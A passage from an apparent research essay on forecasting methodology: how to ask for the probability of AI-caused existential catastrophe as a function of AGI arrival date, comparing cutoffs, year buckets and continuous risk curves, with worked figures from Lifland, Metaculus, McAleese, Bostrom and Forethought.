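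The weights can explain only so much disagreement, because an average can't be lower than the lowest risk that goes into it or higher than the highest. In Schukraft and Favaloro, the Open Philanthropy judges' estimates of the risk given AGI by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Different arrival forecasts alone could produce that spread only if the judges shared a risk curve that reaches 50% or more at some dates and 5% or less at others. The judge near 50% would also need to put nearly all the weight on the dangerous dates. That is possible, since the same judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, but it is more likely that they also disagreed about the danger itself.

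### The conversion to 5.8%

Researchers who compare forecasts often want an overall probability of catastrophe, not one that assumes AGI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared earlier estimates of AI risk with the results of the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts debated their forecasts in teams. One entry in the comparison reads "Future Fund, 2070, 5.8%".

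The calculation assumes that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from Beckstead's 20% in 2043 to his 60% in 2100. By 2070, 27 of the 57 years have passed, which gives

20% + 40% × 27/57 ≈ 38.9%, and 38.9% × 15% ≈ 5.8%.

Using a straight line has little effect on the result. Beckstead's trapezoid, which is higher in the earlier years, gives 41% by 2070 and a result of about 6.2%.

Beckstead's proposition set no deadline for the catastrophe, so 5.8% is the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows at any time. The same table lists Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, which requires the catastrophe to occur by 2070.

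The 5.8% also leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. On the trapezoid, another 19% of the probability falls between 2070 and 2100. If those arrivals carried the 5.4% risk from the earlier example, they would add about 1 percentage point. The figure also appears among estimates of human extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. But Beckstead's proposition included futures in which humanity survives with its potential drastically reduced. Hadshar quotes this broader wording in a footnote, but someone who reads only the table could miss it.

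A second entry converts the prize's lower thresholds into an overall risk of 1.4%. It multiplies the lower threshold for the risk if AGI arrives, 7%, by the 19.5% chance of AGI by 2070 that follows from the lower thresholds for arrival. The result describes someone whom the sceptics had persuaded on all three of the fund's propositions. By the same method, an essay that persuaded Beckstead only about the danger would have won a prize at a higher overall risk of 7% × 38.9%, or about 2.7%.

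### Why ask with a cutoff?

A cutoff question is easy to explain and produces one number. When Michael Dickens complained that the Future Fund's prizes left out important kinds of argument, such as whether money could do much about AI risk, Beckstead replied that the fund wanted to start with something it could "communicate and judge relatively cleanly". He was defending the scope of the prizes, but the same reasoning favours a single cutoff. A judge can decide whether an essay has moved an estimate from 15% to 35%. If an essay raised the estimated risk for 2030, lowered it for 2050 and didn't change it for 2065, the fund would need another rule to decide whether the essay deserved a prize.

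A single number is also easy to reuse. After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed participants about AGI by 2070, using a definition of AGI much like the Future Fund's. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction, given AGI by then, at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 7%. Readers can compare these figures with Beckstead's 15% and Samotsvety's 38%, though the survey asked only about extinction and set a deadline for it. The gap between 1% and 38% shows that these groups do not broadly agree.

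The best argument for cutoffs is that many people have no detailed probability distribution over arrival dates. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar describes the participants' views on timing as inconsistent. In the survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and a 3.8% chance that this would happen before 2070. The AI experts gave 5% and 15%. Any growth spurt before 2070 is also a growth spurt before 2100, so the second number in each pair should be no larger than the first. If experienced forecasters give inconsistent answers for two dates, asking for the risk in each of the next fifty years may produce numbers with very little thought behind them.

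Forecasters without a probability distribution over arrival dates can answer a cutoff question, but their answers still depend on how they weight those dates. Such a forecaster may picture a single scenario, such as AGI arriving in 2045, and report the risk in that scenario. Her answer is then closer to r(2045), the risk given arrival in 2045, than to an average over all dates up to 2070, and nobody else can tell this from the answer alone. Asking one more question, about which date she had in mind, would help.

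A distant cutoff also makes the exact date of arrival less important. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for a "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, about three years before its median for a general one. Two forecasters who expect the same systems in the same years could disagree over whether AGI arrives before 2030 because they define AGI differently, yet agree that it arrives before 2070.

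For some decisions, a funder needs only the average. Beckstead's overall risk of about 6.2% from AGI that arrives by 2070 is the same for every row in the table of possible risks. A foundation comparing the risks of catastrophe from AI and pandemics could use that figure without knowing which row he believes. But to choose between research that would help in 2028 and training that would help in 2045, it would need to know the row.

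## What do year buckets reveal that a cutoff hides?

A funder can find out which row of the table Beckstead believes by asking him for the risk from AGI that arrives between 2043 and 2070. His answer, his 15% and his arrival forecast would together determine the risk for the earlier dates. With year buckets, the funder asks for the risk in each period directly.

Lifland used five periods in his September 2022 thread, which he posted on two forums whose readers are very interested in AI risk. He also answered the questions himself and estimated how likely AGI was to arrive in each period.

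| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival | Risk if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Before filling in the periods, he put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. He cited the periods' total of 50.45% as a sign that the two estimates were consistent.

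### Lifland's reasons

Lifland divided his 50% probability that humanity succeeds into three parts. He gave 10% to futures in which alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, turns out to be fairly easy. He gave 20% to futures in which researchers solve alignment through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AI systems but without much help from governments. He gave the last 20% to futures in which the same hard work succeeds because governments and companies also coordinate to slow down, leaving plenty of time to study systems that are useful but can't yet cause a catastrophe.

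He thought an early arrival would do little harm if alignment is easy. It would matter most if success depends mainly on technical work, since extra years allow more research and let the field recruit more people. But he also thought that, under some assumptions, a later arrival leaves less time with powerful systems to study. If success depends on coordination, he wasn't sure whether delay would help or hurt. Later AGI probably comes with more warning shots (smaller accidents that alert people to the danger), but the companies or countries in the lead by then might not care about alignment at all.

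He concluded that the arrival date matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", and translated that very roughly into the five risks. They fall by exactly 5 percentage points from each period to the next, although the shortest period lasts just over two years and the last covers everything after 2060. This is close to a constant fall for each doubling of the time until AGI, but someone with only a general sense that the risk declines might also choose evenly spaced numbers.

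### How other people answered

About 40 accounts entered forecasts in the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo accidentally voted twice because the two forums shared a poll. In October he told readers that Metaculus now had a question on the subject.

Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) uses the same periods, except that the last one ends in 2099. In late 2025 the figures for the five periods were 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%. The site labelled them "My Prediction", but they are most likely the community's figures, because the column beside them for the viewer's own forecast was empty.

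The next table compares them with the thread. The readers' column gives the median for each period, counting Kokotajlo once.

| AGI arrives | Lifland | Readers of the thread | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 87% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 65% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 46% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 34% | 15% (to 2099) |

All three columns decline, but the readers' medians fall by 53 points and Lifland's estimates by only 20. Overall estimates would not show this difference, because weighting the readers' medians by Lifland's arrival probabilities gives a total of about 49%, almost the same as his 50.45%. The readers are more worried than he is about AGI in the late 2020s and less worried about AGI after 2060, so they have more reason to think a delay would make the world safer.

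Lifland's check can't confirm the slope either, because a flat 50% in every period would also have passed it. It could only have revealed a serious inconsistency between his total and his five risks.

Individual answers differ even more. Oliver Habryka's risk estimates fall only from 92% to 87% over the first four periods, while another reader's fall from 99% before 2025 to 25% after 2060. Two people gave a higher risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI before 2025. Unless they misread the questions, those two disagree with everyone else about whether delay helps.

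The levels deserve less trust than the direction of the slope. People who answer a forum poll about AI catastrophe probably worry about it more than most, and the Metaculus figures are lower than the readers' medians in every period. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), another Metaculus question, covers only extinction within five years of AGI. In October 2025, its 142 forecasters gave a much lower figure of 2%. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe and the deadline is short, so the 2% doesn't contradict the 15% to 50% in the table. But the two sets of numbers probably came from different people, or from people imagining different kinds of future.

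### Why cutoffs flatten the slope

A forecaster who gives a risk and an arrival probability for each period has also answered the cutoff question at the end of each period. For AGI by 2040, Lifland's implied answer is (0.65 + 4.8 + 15.4) / 37, or about 56%. The other columns below combine his arrival probabilities with the other two sets of risks.

| AGI arrives by | Lifland | Readers of the thread | Metaculus |
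|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 65% | 87% | 50% |
| 2030 | 61% | 75% | 50% |
| 2040 | 56% | 68% | 33% |
| 2060 | 54% | 59% | 26% |

The risks decline more slowly here than in the table of periods. On the Metaculus figures, AGI that arrives between 2040 and 2060 carries a risk of 16%, but the risk given AGI by 2060 is 26%. The cutoff still includes the dangerous early dates, and moving it later only dilutes them:

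risk by 2060 = (37/62) × risk by 2040 + (25/62) × risk from 2040 to 2060

In the answer for 2060, 60% of the weight is still on arrival dates before 2040. Unless a forecaster changes her arrival forecast, her answer for 2060 must therefore be at least 60% of her answer for 2040, however safe she thinks AGI would be in the 2050s. Lifland puts the risk 10 points lower for arrival in 2040 to 2060 than for arrival in 2025 to 2030. But his cutoff answers are 56% for 2040 and 54% for 2060, a 2-point difference that could suggest arrival dates hardly matter to him.

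In principle we can reverse the calculation and recover the risk in each period from the cutoff answers, but people round their answers, and rounding can destroy the slope. Suppose Lifland had answered only the cutoff questions, to the nearest 5 points. He would have said 60% by 2030, 55% by 2040 and 55% by 2060. With his arrival probabilities, the risk for the 2030s comes out at

(0.55 × 37 − 0.60 × 9) / 28 ≈ 53%,

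and the risk for 2040 to 2060 at 55%. The danger now seems to rise with time, which is the opposite of what he believes. If he had rounded his answers for the separate periods to the nearest 5 points, nothing would have changed, because they were already multiples of 5.

Buckets are less convenient when the cutoff someone wants falls inside one. The contests' date of 2070 falls in Lifland's last period, and he didn't say how much of its 38% is for the 2060s. If the risk is 45% throughout that period, his answer for AGI by 2070 must be between 50% and 54%. That places him at or just above the most worried of the Open Philanthropy judges.

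### Problems with the periods

A long period can hide the same kind of variation as a cutoff. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each year of delay lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. At that rate, the risk falls by about 5 points between 2025 and 2030 but by about 20 between 2040 and 2060, and a forecaster has to give one answer for all 20 years. The boundaries also produce jumps that nobody believes in. Taken literally, the Metaculus figures imply that the risk drops from 50% to 28% overnight at the end of 2029, and drawing a smooth line through them requires further assumptions about the years in between.

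Lifland's last period has a different problem. His five arrival probabilities add up to 100%, so the 38% for "after 2060" must include any chance that AGI never arrives. But his risk estimate for that period is conditional on AGI arriving. If 10 of the 38 points are for AGI never arriving, and AI causes no catastrophe in those futures, his overall risk falls from 50.45% to about 46%. Metaculus avoids this problem by stopping in 2099, but this leaves out every later arrival. To calculate an overall risk from its figures, a forecaster would need two more risk estimates, one for AGI arriving after 2099 and one for a world without AGI.

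Periods also expire. The first one ended on December 31, 2024, without AGI by any common definition. Almost a year later Metaculus still showed 50% for it, a number that is no longer useful for any decision. In October 2026 the second period has a little over three years left, so a forecaster who answers now is considering AGI in late 2026 to 2029, while people who answered in 2022 were considering five full years that had not yet begun. A change in the figure could reflect new evidence about the danger or just the loss of the early years. Metaculus doesn't plan to resolve the question until January 2125, so few forecasters can expect to see a score.

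A questionnaire could instead use periods such as "within five years" or "in five to fifteen years". Those periods never expire, but the calendar years they cover depend on when someone answers, so forecasters surveyed a few years apart would be answering about different ranges of arrival dates.

Vague definitions cause more trouble for periods than for distant cutoffs. A reader of Lifland's thread, Roddy MacSween, asked him which definition of AGI he was using and got no reply. The Metaculus median dates for a "weakly general" and a general AI system fall on either side of the 2030 boundary, so two forecasters who expect the same events could place AGI's arrival in different periods. On the late 2025 figures, one would report a risk near 50% and the other near 28%.

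The definition of AGI affects the risk as well as the date. Another reader asked whether Lifland's numbers implied that misaligned AGI always leads to catastrophe. Lifland replied that he hadn't meant that. He thought people very likely need to solve alignment at some point, but he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a disaster on this scale, especially if the definition of AGI is weak.

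Many people in the thread answered even the questions about unlikely periods, with 39 giving a risk for AGI before 2025 and 41 giving one for AGI after 2060. It is harder to tell how much thought they gave their answers. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within 28 months has to imagine being badly wrong about the technology, and then judge how dangerous that surprising world would be. A careless answer is also hard to spot from the total, because an unlikely period adds little to it. If Lifland had written 95% instead of 65% for the first period, his total would have risen by only 0.3 points.

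### Does the choice of periods influence the answers?

When people know little about a subject, they tend to start by treating the listed possibilities as equally likely. Their answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect that psychologists call partition dependence.

Ding and Feldman (*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, 2025) used 603 American participants to repeat four studies from a 2003 paper by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Each participant saw one of two wordings of the same questions. Some were asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't. Others were asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Splitting the probability evenly gives 50% under the first wording and 14%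 under the second. The median answers were about 24% and 15%.

Answers to a question about whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday moved in the other direction, as the theory predicts. The median was 71%, or five days out of seven, when the wording brought the seven days to mind, and 60% when it suggested a simple yes or no.

The effect also appeared when participants had some information. They read that a company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and saw part of a letter describing one applicant as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Their median estimate of her chance of an offer was 70% with the yes-or-no wording and 50% with wording that compared her with the other applicants. Fox and Rottenstreich's medians had been 40% and 23%.

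Most of the effects were smaller than in the original study, and some disappeared. The wording made no clear difference to estimates of the chance that IBM would have the day's biggest rise among 30 leading shares. It also didn't change how many people preferred a chance to win $50 on IBM to a certain $10, although in the original study twice as many people chose the bet under the yes-or-no wording.

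Expertise and money don't necessarily remove the bias. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) reports partition dependence in experimental markets, including one that ran for several weeks on basketball and World Cup football, and a consistent pattern in real markets on economic statistics and in horse racing. According to Caltech, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running, based on data from 6.3 million starts.

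*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model in which a stated probability combines a person's support for the event with a prior belief. A simple version shows what this could do to arrival forecasts. Suppose a forecaster really believes there is a 9% chance of AGI before 2030, as Lifland did, but her answers put 20% of the weight on an even split. Lifland's list has two of its five periods before 2030, so she would say

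0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 40% ≈ 15%.

If the list had one period before 2030 and split the years after 2060 into three, making six in all, she would say about 10.5%. Her overall risk would change less. With Lifland's five periods and five risks, the same bias raises the overall risk from 50.45% to about 51.4%.

Lifland himself can't have given an even split this much weight when he estimated the arrival dates. Under the same model, any weight above 5% would have raised his probability of arrival before 2025 above the 1% he gave, even if he thought arrival that early was impossible.

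The risk questions work differently, because each one asks whether a catastrophe will happen, so an even split gives 50% however many periods there are. A bias towards 50% would lower high answers and raise low ones, making the slope look flatter than the forecaster believes it is. If an even split had 20% of the weight, a decline from 87% to 34% would appear as a decline from about 80% to 37%. The readers who answered 3% or 99% show little sign of this bias. The two figures of 50% on Metaculus are harder to interpret, since they could come from careful thought or from having no idea. The bias may also vary between periods, because people lean more on an even split where they know less, according to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*.

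Earlier answers can influence later ones too. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) modelled experts' answers to online surveys as a mixture of their real beliefs, partition dependence and anchoring on their previous answers. A forecaster who has just written 60% for one period may subtract a little to get the next answer. Lifland's even steps of 5 points could have come about this way, though his reasons for expecting a mild decline would also explain them.

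The experiments on weather, job offers, shares and sport don't show how large these effects are for AI. A forecasting site could measure them by giving half its forecasters Lifland's five periods and the other half a list with fewer early periods and more late ones, then comparing the two groups' probabilities for AGI before 2030. It could also randomize the order of the risk questions to see whether forecasters who start with the earliest period report a different slope from those who start with the latest.

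## Can risk be elicited as a continuous function of arrival date?

A risk curve, r(t), gives a separate risk for each arrival date, so it avoids the jumps that come from grouping years into buckets. Researchers can ask about a few individual years and join up the answers, let the forecaster draw the curve or choose a formula for it, or build a model of what makes AI dangerous and calculate the risk for each date. As of October 2026, no large survey appears to have asked forecasters for a whole curve, and each known example is the work of one or two people.

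### Joining up a few anchor years

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 puts the risk at 40% if AGI arrives in 2030, 20% if it arrives in 2040 and 10% if it arrives in 2060. The simplest way to fill in the years between two of these anchors, a and b, is a straight line:

r(t) = r(a) + (r(b) − r(a)) × (t − a) / (b − a)

For 2034 this gives 40% − 20% × 4/10 = 32%.

Weighting the curve by her arrival probabilities gives an overall risk. In the table, AGI is assumed to be equally likely to arrive at any date within a period, so the average risk along each straight line is the risk at its midpoint. The curve stays flat at the nearest anchor's value before the first anchor and after the last. She puts the risk at zero if AGI never arrives.

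| AGI arrives | Probability | Average risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| After 2060 | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Never | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 23% |

Her curve also gives the risk for cutoff dates she wasn't asked about. For AGI by 2050, half of her probability for 2040 to 2060 counts, at an average risk of 17.5%, so the implied risk is (8 + 10.5 + 1.75) / 65, or about 31%.

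How the anchors are joined makes little difference. If the risk fell by a constant percentage each year instead of along straight lines, the total would be 22.5% instead of 23%. Assumptions about the years outside the anchors can matter more. If the risk kept falling by half a point a year after 2060, reaching zero in 2080, and her 15% were spread evenly up to 2100, those years would contribute about 0.4% instead of 1.5%. A researcher with time for one more question should probably ask about a very early or very late year rather than another in the middle.

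Researchers can also take anchor dates from each forecaster's own arrival distribution. Assuming that AGI arrives at some point, they could find the dates by which the forecaster gives it a one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths chance of having arrived, then ask for the risk at each. These dates are the medians of the early, middle and late thirds of that distribution, so a plain average of the three risks roughly equals the forecaster's overall risk estimate given AGI. The drawback is that two forecasters will usually answer about different years.

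### Drawing the curve or choosing a formula

A forecaster who draws her curve on a screen can include a plateau or a sudden drop. A formula requires fewer judgements but limits the shape. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses

risk at launch = p₀ × e^(−kt), where k = −ln(1 − g).

Here p₀ is the risk if developers launched superintelligence today, t is the number of years until they do, and g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. A forecaster would only need to supply p₀ and g. If p₀ is 50% and g is 2%, the risk is 49% for a launch in one year, 33% for a launch in 20 years and 18% for a launch in 50.

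Stephen McAleese's straight line in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also starts at 50% and reaches 49% after a year, but it keeps falling by 1 percentage point annually and reaches zero after 50 years. Two people could therefore agree on the risk today and on how much the next year of research would reduce it, but differ by 18 percentage points on the risk if AI arrives in the 2070s.

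Neither formula allows the risk to fall and later rise again, yet two people at Forethought, identified as Mia and Will, both gave estimates that follow this pattern. They estimated the risk of extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, for three possible dates of full automation of AI research. Both assumed that humanity avoids an AI takeover.

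### Models that produce a curve

Mia reached her figures with a small model. She estimated how likely the United States or China is to gain a decisive advantage over every rival, and how likely power is to end up in a few hands in each case.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | US gains decisive advantage | Risk if so | China gains decisive advantage | Risk if so | Result | Mia's stated risk |
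|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 22% | 10% | 50% | 23.7% | 24% |
| 2035 | 55% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20.5% | 20% |
| 2045 | 35% | 7% | 50% | 50% | 27.5% | 25% |

Later automation gives Americans more time to guard against a coup, but it also makes Chinese dominance more likely, and by 2045 the second effect is larger. Will puts the risk at about 20% if automation arrives in 2027, 13.5% at a date in between, and 20% in 2045. A survey covering only 2027 and 2045 would have missed the dip and produced an almost flat line. Forethought also argues that later automation makes AI takeover less likely, but it published no figures for takeover, so nobody can combine the two dangers into a full risk curve.

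McAleese's model covers existential catastrophe from superintelligence. He chose 50% as the starting point because researchers had done only a little alignment work by 2022. He reasoned that the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment, and that Ord's 10% assumes a serious effort over the whole century.

He then considered three influences on the rate of progress. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which slows later progress. The number of researchers is growing, which speeds it up. And as superintelligence gets closer, experiments are more likely to use the techniques that will produce it. He guessed that these influences roughly cancel out, giving a straight line. A fall of 1 percentage point a year from 50% amounts to assuming that alignment takes about 50 years to solve.

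The rest of the model covers what else could go wrong during a delay. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up while the world remains vulnerable to them. Step risks, such as superintelligence, come all at once when someone invents a dangerous technology. A safe superintelligence could protect humanity from the other dangers, so delaying it prolongs exposure to them. McAleese used Ord's estimates to put the combined state risks at about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of alignment research would remove. If state risks were the only other dangers, he thought humanity could wait 1,000 years.

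Other new technologies are a bigger problem. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put their combined risk this century at about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. He concluded that delaying AI lowers total risk if the risk from these other technologies is fairly low or falling, but may raise it if that risk is growing or exceeds the risk from AI.

If the 8% risk were spread evenly over a century, each year of delay would add less than a tenth of a point, which favours delay by a wide margin. But step risks don't arrive evenly. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. If a one-year delay meant facing that entire risk before superintelligence could help, it would add about 3 points of risk and remove only 1. Whether to delay then depends on the order in which the technologies arrive, which McAleese's curve doesn't show.

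McAleese's curve also fits poorly with his overall estimate. He calls Ord's 10% for the century reasonable, and he cites Ajeya Cotra's median date of 2040 for transformative AI, which he lists in the same column as superintelligence. His curve is still at 32% in 2040, so a 50% chance of arrival by then would contribute at least 16 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 10%. McAleese says his numbers are very uncertain but argues that the right order of magnitude is good enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That is precise enough to compare AI with asteroids, but too coarse to compare a 10% risk from AI with an 8% risk from other technologies.

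He also discusses war, genetically enhanced researchers and cheap computer hardware, but leaves them out of the calculation. Cheap hardware could make the risk rise with time, because more groups could build superintelligence, including ones too poor to afford safety teams.

Similar curves can lead to opposite advice. Bostrom's simplest timing model looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if a launch succeeds. The best waiting time is

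t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. If it falls by only 2% a year, close to McAleese's line at the start, they should launch immediately and accept the 50%.

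McAleese uses almost the same curve of risk against arrival date as Bostrom, but he would wait if the other dangers were small. He wants to minimise existential risk, and every year of research lowers it. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, so the lives lost in each year of waiting outweigh the added safety. Bostrom also says that his models do not imply any particular policy.

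### Problems with single years and smooth curves

A risk curve requires the forecaster to suppose that AGI arrives in a particular year, such as 2031. Half of the probability in the current Metaculus forecast falls within a span of about eight and a half years, so even a year near the middle has only about a 6% chance of being the arrival year. She probably has no reason to think 2031 differs from 2032, but she may invent a story to explain why AGI arrived in 2031, perhaps involving one company's next data centre, and then report the risk in that story. Asking about arrival between 2030 and 2032 gives nearly the same information with a less peculiar condition.

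Asking about every year requires more precision than people have. If a forecaster believes that the risk falls by 1 point a year and rounds to the nearest 5 points, her answers will stay the same for five years and then drop by 5 points. We would learn little more from fifty yearly questions than from ten questions spaced five years apart. Will gave his estimates to a tenth of a percentage point, while Mia described several of hers as "illegible guesses". Both accepted that on a different day, their estimates could easily have implied that a different arrival date would lead to the best future.

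A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes. The forecaster with three anchors expects the risk to fall from 40% in 2030 to 20% in 2040. Suppose the whole fall comes from an international treaty that halves the risk as soon as it takes effect. The risk given arrival in 2034 is then 20% if the treaty takes effect at the start of 2032, but 40% if it takes effect at the start of 2038. The straight line gives 32%, which is wrong in both cases. Her overall risk differs less, at about 21% with the early treaty and 25% with the late one, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

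If the forecaster doesn't know when the treaty will come, the smooth line may be exactly what she believes. A treaty that is equally likely to take effect at any time in the 2030s has a 40% chance of being in force by the start of 2034. If she puts the risk at 40% without the treaty and 20% with it, her estimate for that date is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%. But she should move to 20% if governments sign the treaty and towards 40% if they abandon it, and someone who has only her curve can't predict either change.

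Technical progress can be just as abrupt. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety improves very quickly once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He assumes that progress slows after a few weeks or months, and again after about a year. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, falls by 5% a year for the five years before the system exists, and then falls at a rate of 70% a year for six months. It would be 39% after the five years and 21% after the next six months. In this example, the year in which AGI arrives matters less than whether its developers wait six months before launching it.

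Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. They begin with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The probability that the system fails a safety test equals its risk. If they run a test before further safety work, a failure raises their estimate to about 80% and a pass lowers it to about 20%. Safety work that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year would take about 18 years to lower the risk from 50% to 20%. For a forecaster who accepts this model, one test result may be more informative about risk than the decade of arrival.

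### Conditional questions in other fields

Statisticians have standard procedures for asking experts about one uncertain quantity given another. One is the extension method in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). The expert first gives a probability distribution for one quantity, Y, and then says what she would expect for a second quantity, X, at given values of Y. Combining the two yields a distribution for X. In drug development, Y might be a drug's effect on tumour size and X its effect on survival.

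For AI risk, Y would be the arrival date and X would be whether a catastrophe happens. This X would be simpler than the continuous quantity that SHELF's tools for the extension method expect, because the forecaster needs to give only one probability for each date.

SHELF also asks experts for a small number of probability judgements rather than a complete curve. According to *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, the software fits a range of standard distributions to those judgements, then shows the expert further probabilities and percentiles that follow from each fit.

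A survey about AI could copy this last step. The forecaster with anchors of 40%, 20% and 10% would see her curve, her overall risk of 23% and her implied answer of 31% for AGI by 2050. If she thought 31% was far too high, she could revise an anchor or her arrival probabilities. She could also compare a straight line with a curve that drops suddenly and choose the one closer to her view. This would help her express her beliefs accurately, but it can't make up for her not having thought about the 2050s.

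### Scenarios instead of dates

Another approach replaces the date with a description of how far AI has progressed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the Forecasting Research Institute, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about three scenarios for 2030. Its questions covered economic effects, not catastrophe.

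In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario. They also forecast the economy, both overall and assuming each scenario happens.

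On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%. Their overall forecasts stayed close to historical trends and fairly close to each other. When assuming rapid progress, they expected annual growth of 3.5% and disagreed much more. Karger and colleagues calculated that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, not about how soon it would arrive. The same design could show whether people who disagree about AI risk differ over the speed of progress or over the danger itself.

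Respondents also share a fairly concrete picture of the technology, so they can answer without agreeing on a definition of AGI. But each scenario combines research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. Someone who expects excellent AI scientists and clumsy robots has to decide which scenario is closest overall.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects to a similar question because respondents could choose only slow, moderate or rapid progress. Someone who expects AI to improve less than the slow scenario describes still has to choose that scenario as the best match. The probability assigned to the slow scenario is therefore the chance that it fits best, which differs from the chance that the abilities it describes exist by 2030. Any forecast "given slow progress" likewise covers both slow progress and almost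 no progress.

A bigger problem for questions about arrival dates is that all three scenarios describe 2030. AGI in 2036 and AGI in 2065 could both follow slow progress up to 2030, so this design can't separate the risks at those two dates.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, used a narrower condition. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This condition would be easier to check than one about AGI, but "by 2027" is still a fixed cutoff.

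Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used four scenarios for 2030 to examine AI risk at a workshop. The workshop had around 20 participants, but each question in the report received only five or six forecasts on average, and the organisers warned against treating the results as fully authoritative. Each extra scenario adds another set of questions, which is hard for a small group to handle.

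A forecaster can turn scenario answers into a risk curve if she also says how likely each scenario is at each date. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests a useful pair of scenarios by separating the arrival date from takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose she puts the risk at 40% with a fast takeoff and 10% with a slow one, whatever the date. She thinks a fast takeoff has a 60% chance if AGI arrives in 2030 and a 30% chance if it arrives in 2045. Her risk curve then passes through

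- 2030: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%
- 2045: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

The risk falls by 9 points only because a slow takeoff becomes more likely. If the forecaster were asked only about dates, her answers would show the decline but not the reason for it.

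## Which wording choices change what the number means?

A forecaster's estimate of catastrophe risk if AGI arrives in 2040 depends on how the question defines AGI and catastrophe, and on how much time it allows for the catastrophe to occur. Changing any of these can move her estimate by several percentage points, or even double it, even though her beliefs stay the same.

### Four definitions of AGI

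The main questions set quite different conditions for arrival.

| Source | What has to be true | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | People could affordably build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and that makes plans with an understanding of power | That anyone builds it, or that it can do most jobs |
| Open Philanthropy | People can quickly and affordably train AI to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less | That businesses use it |
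| Beckstead and colleagues | AI changes the world as much as cheap AI workers able to do any job would | Any particular list of abilities |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | Any effect on the economy |

Carlsmith deliberately set his threshold low to include any system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he accepted that some of these systems might not be very threatening. He had not heard of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

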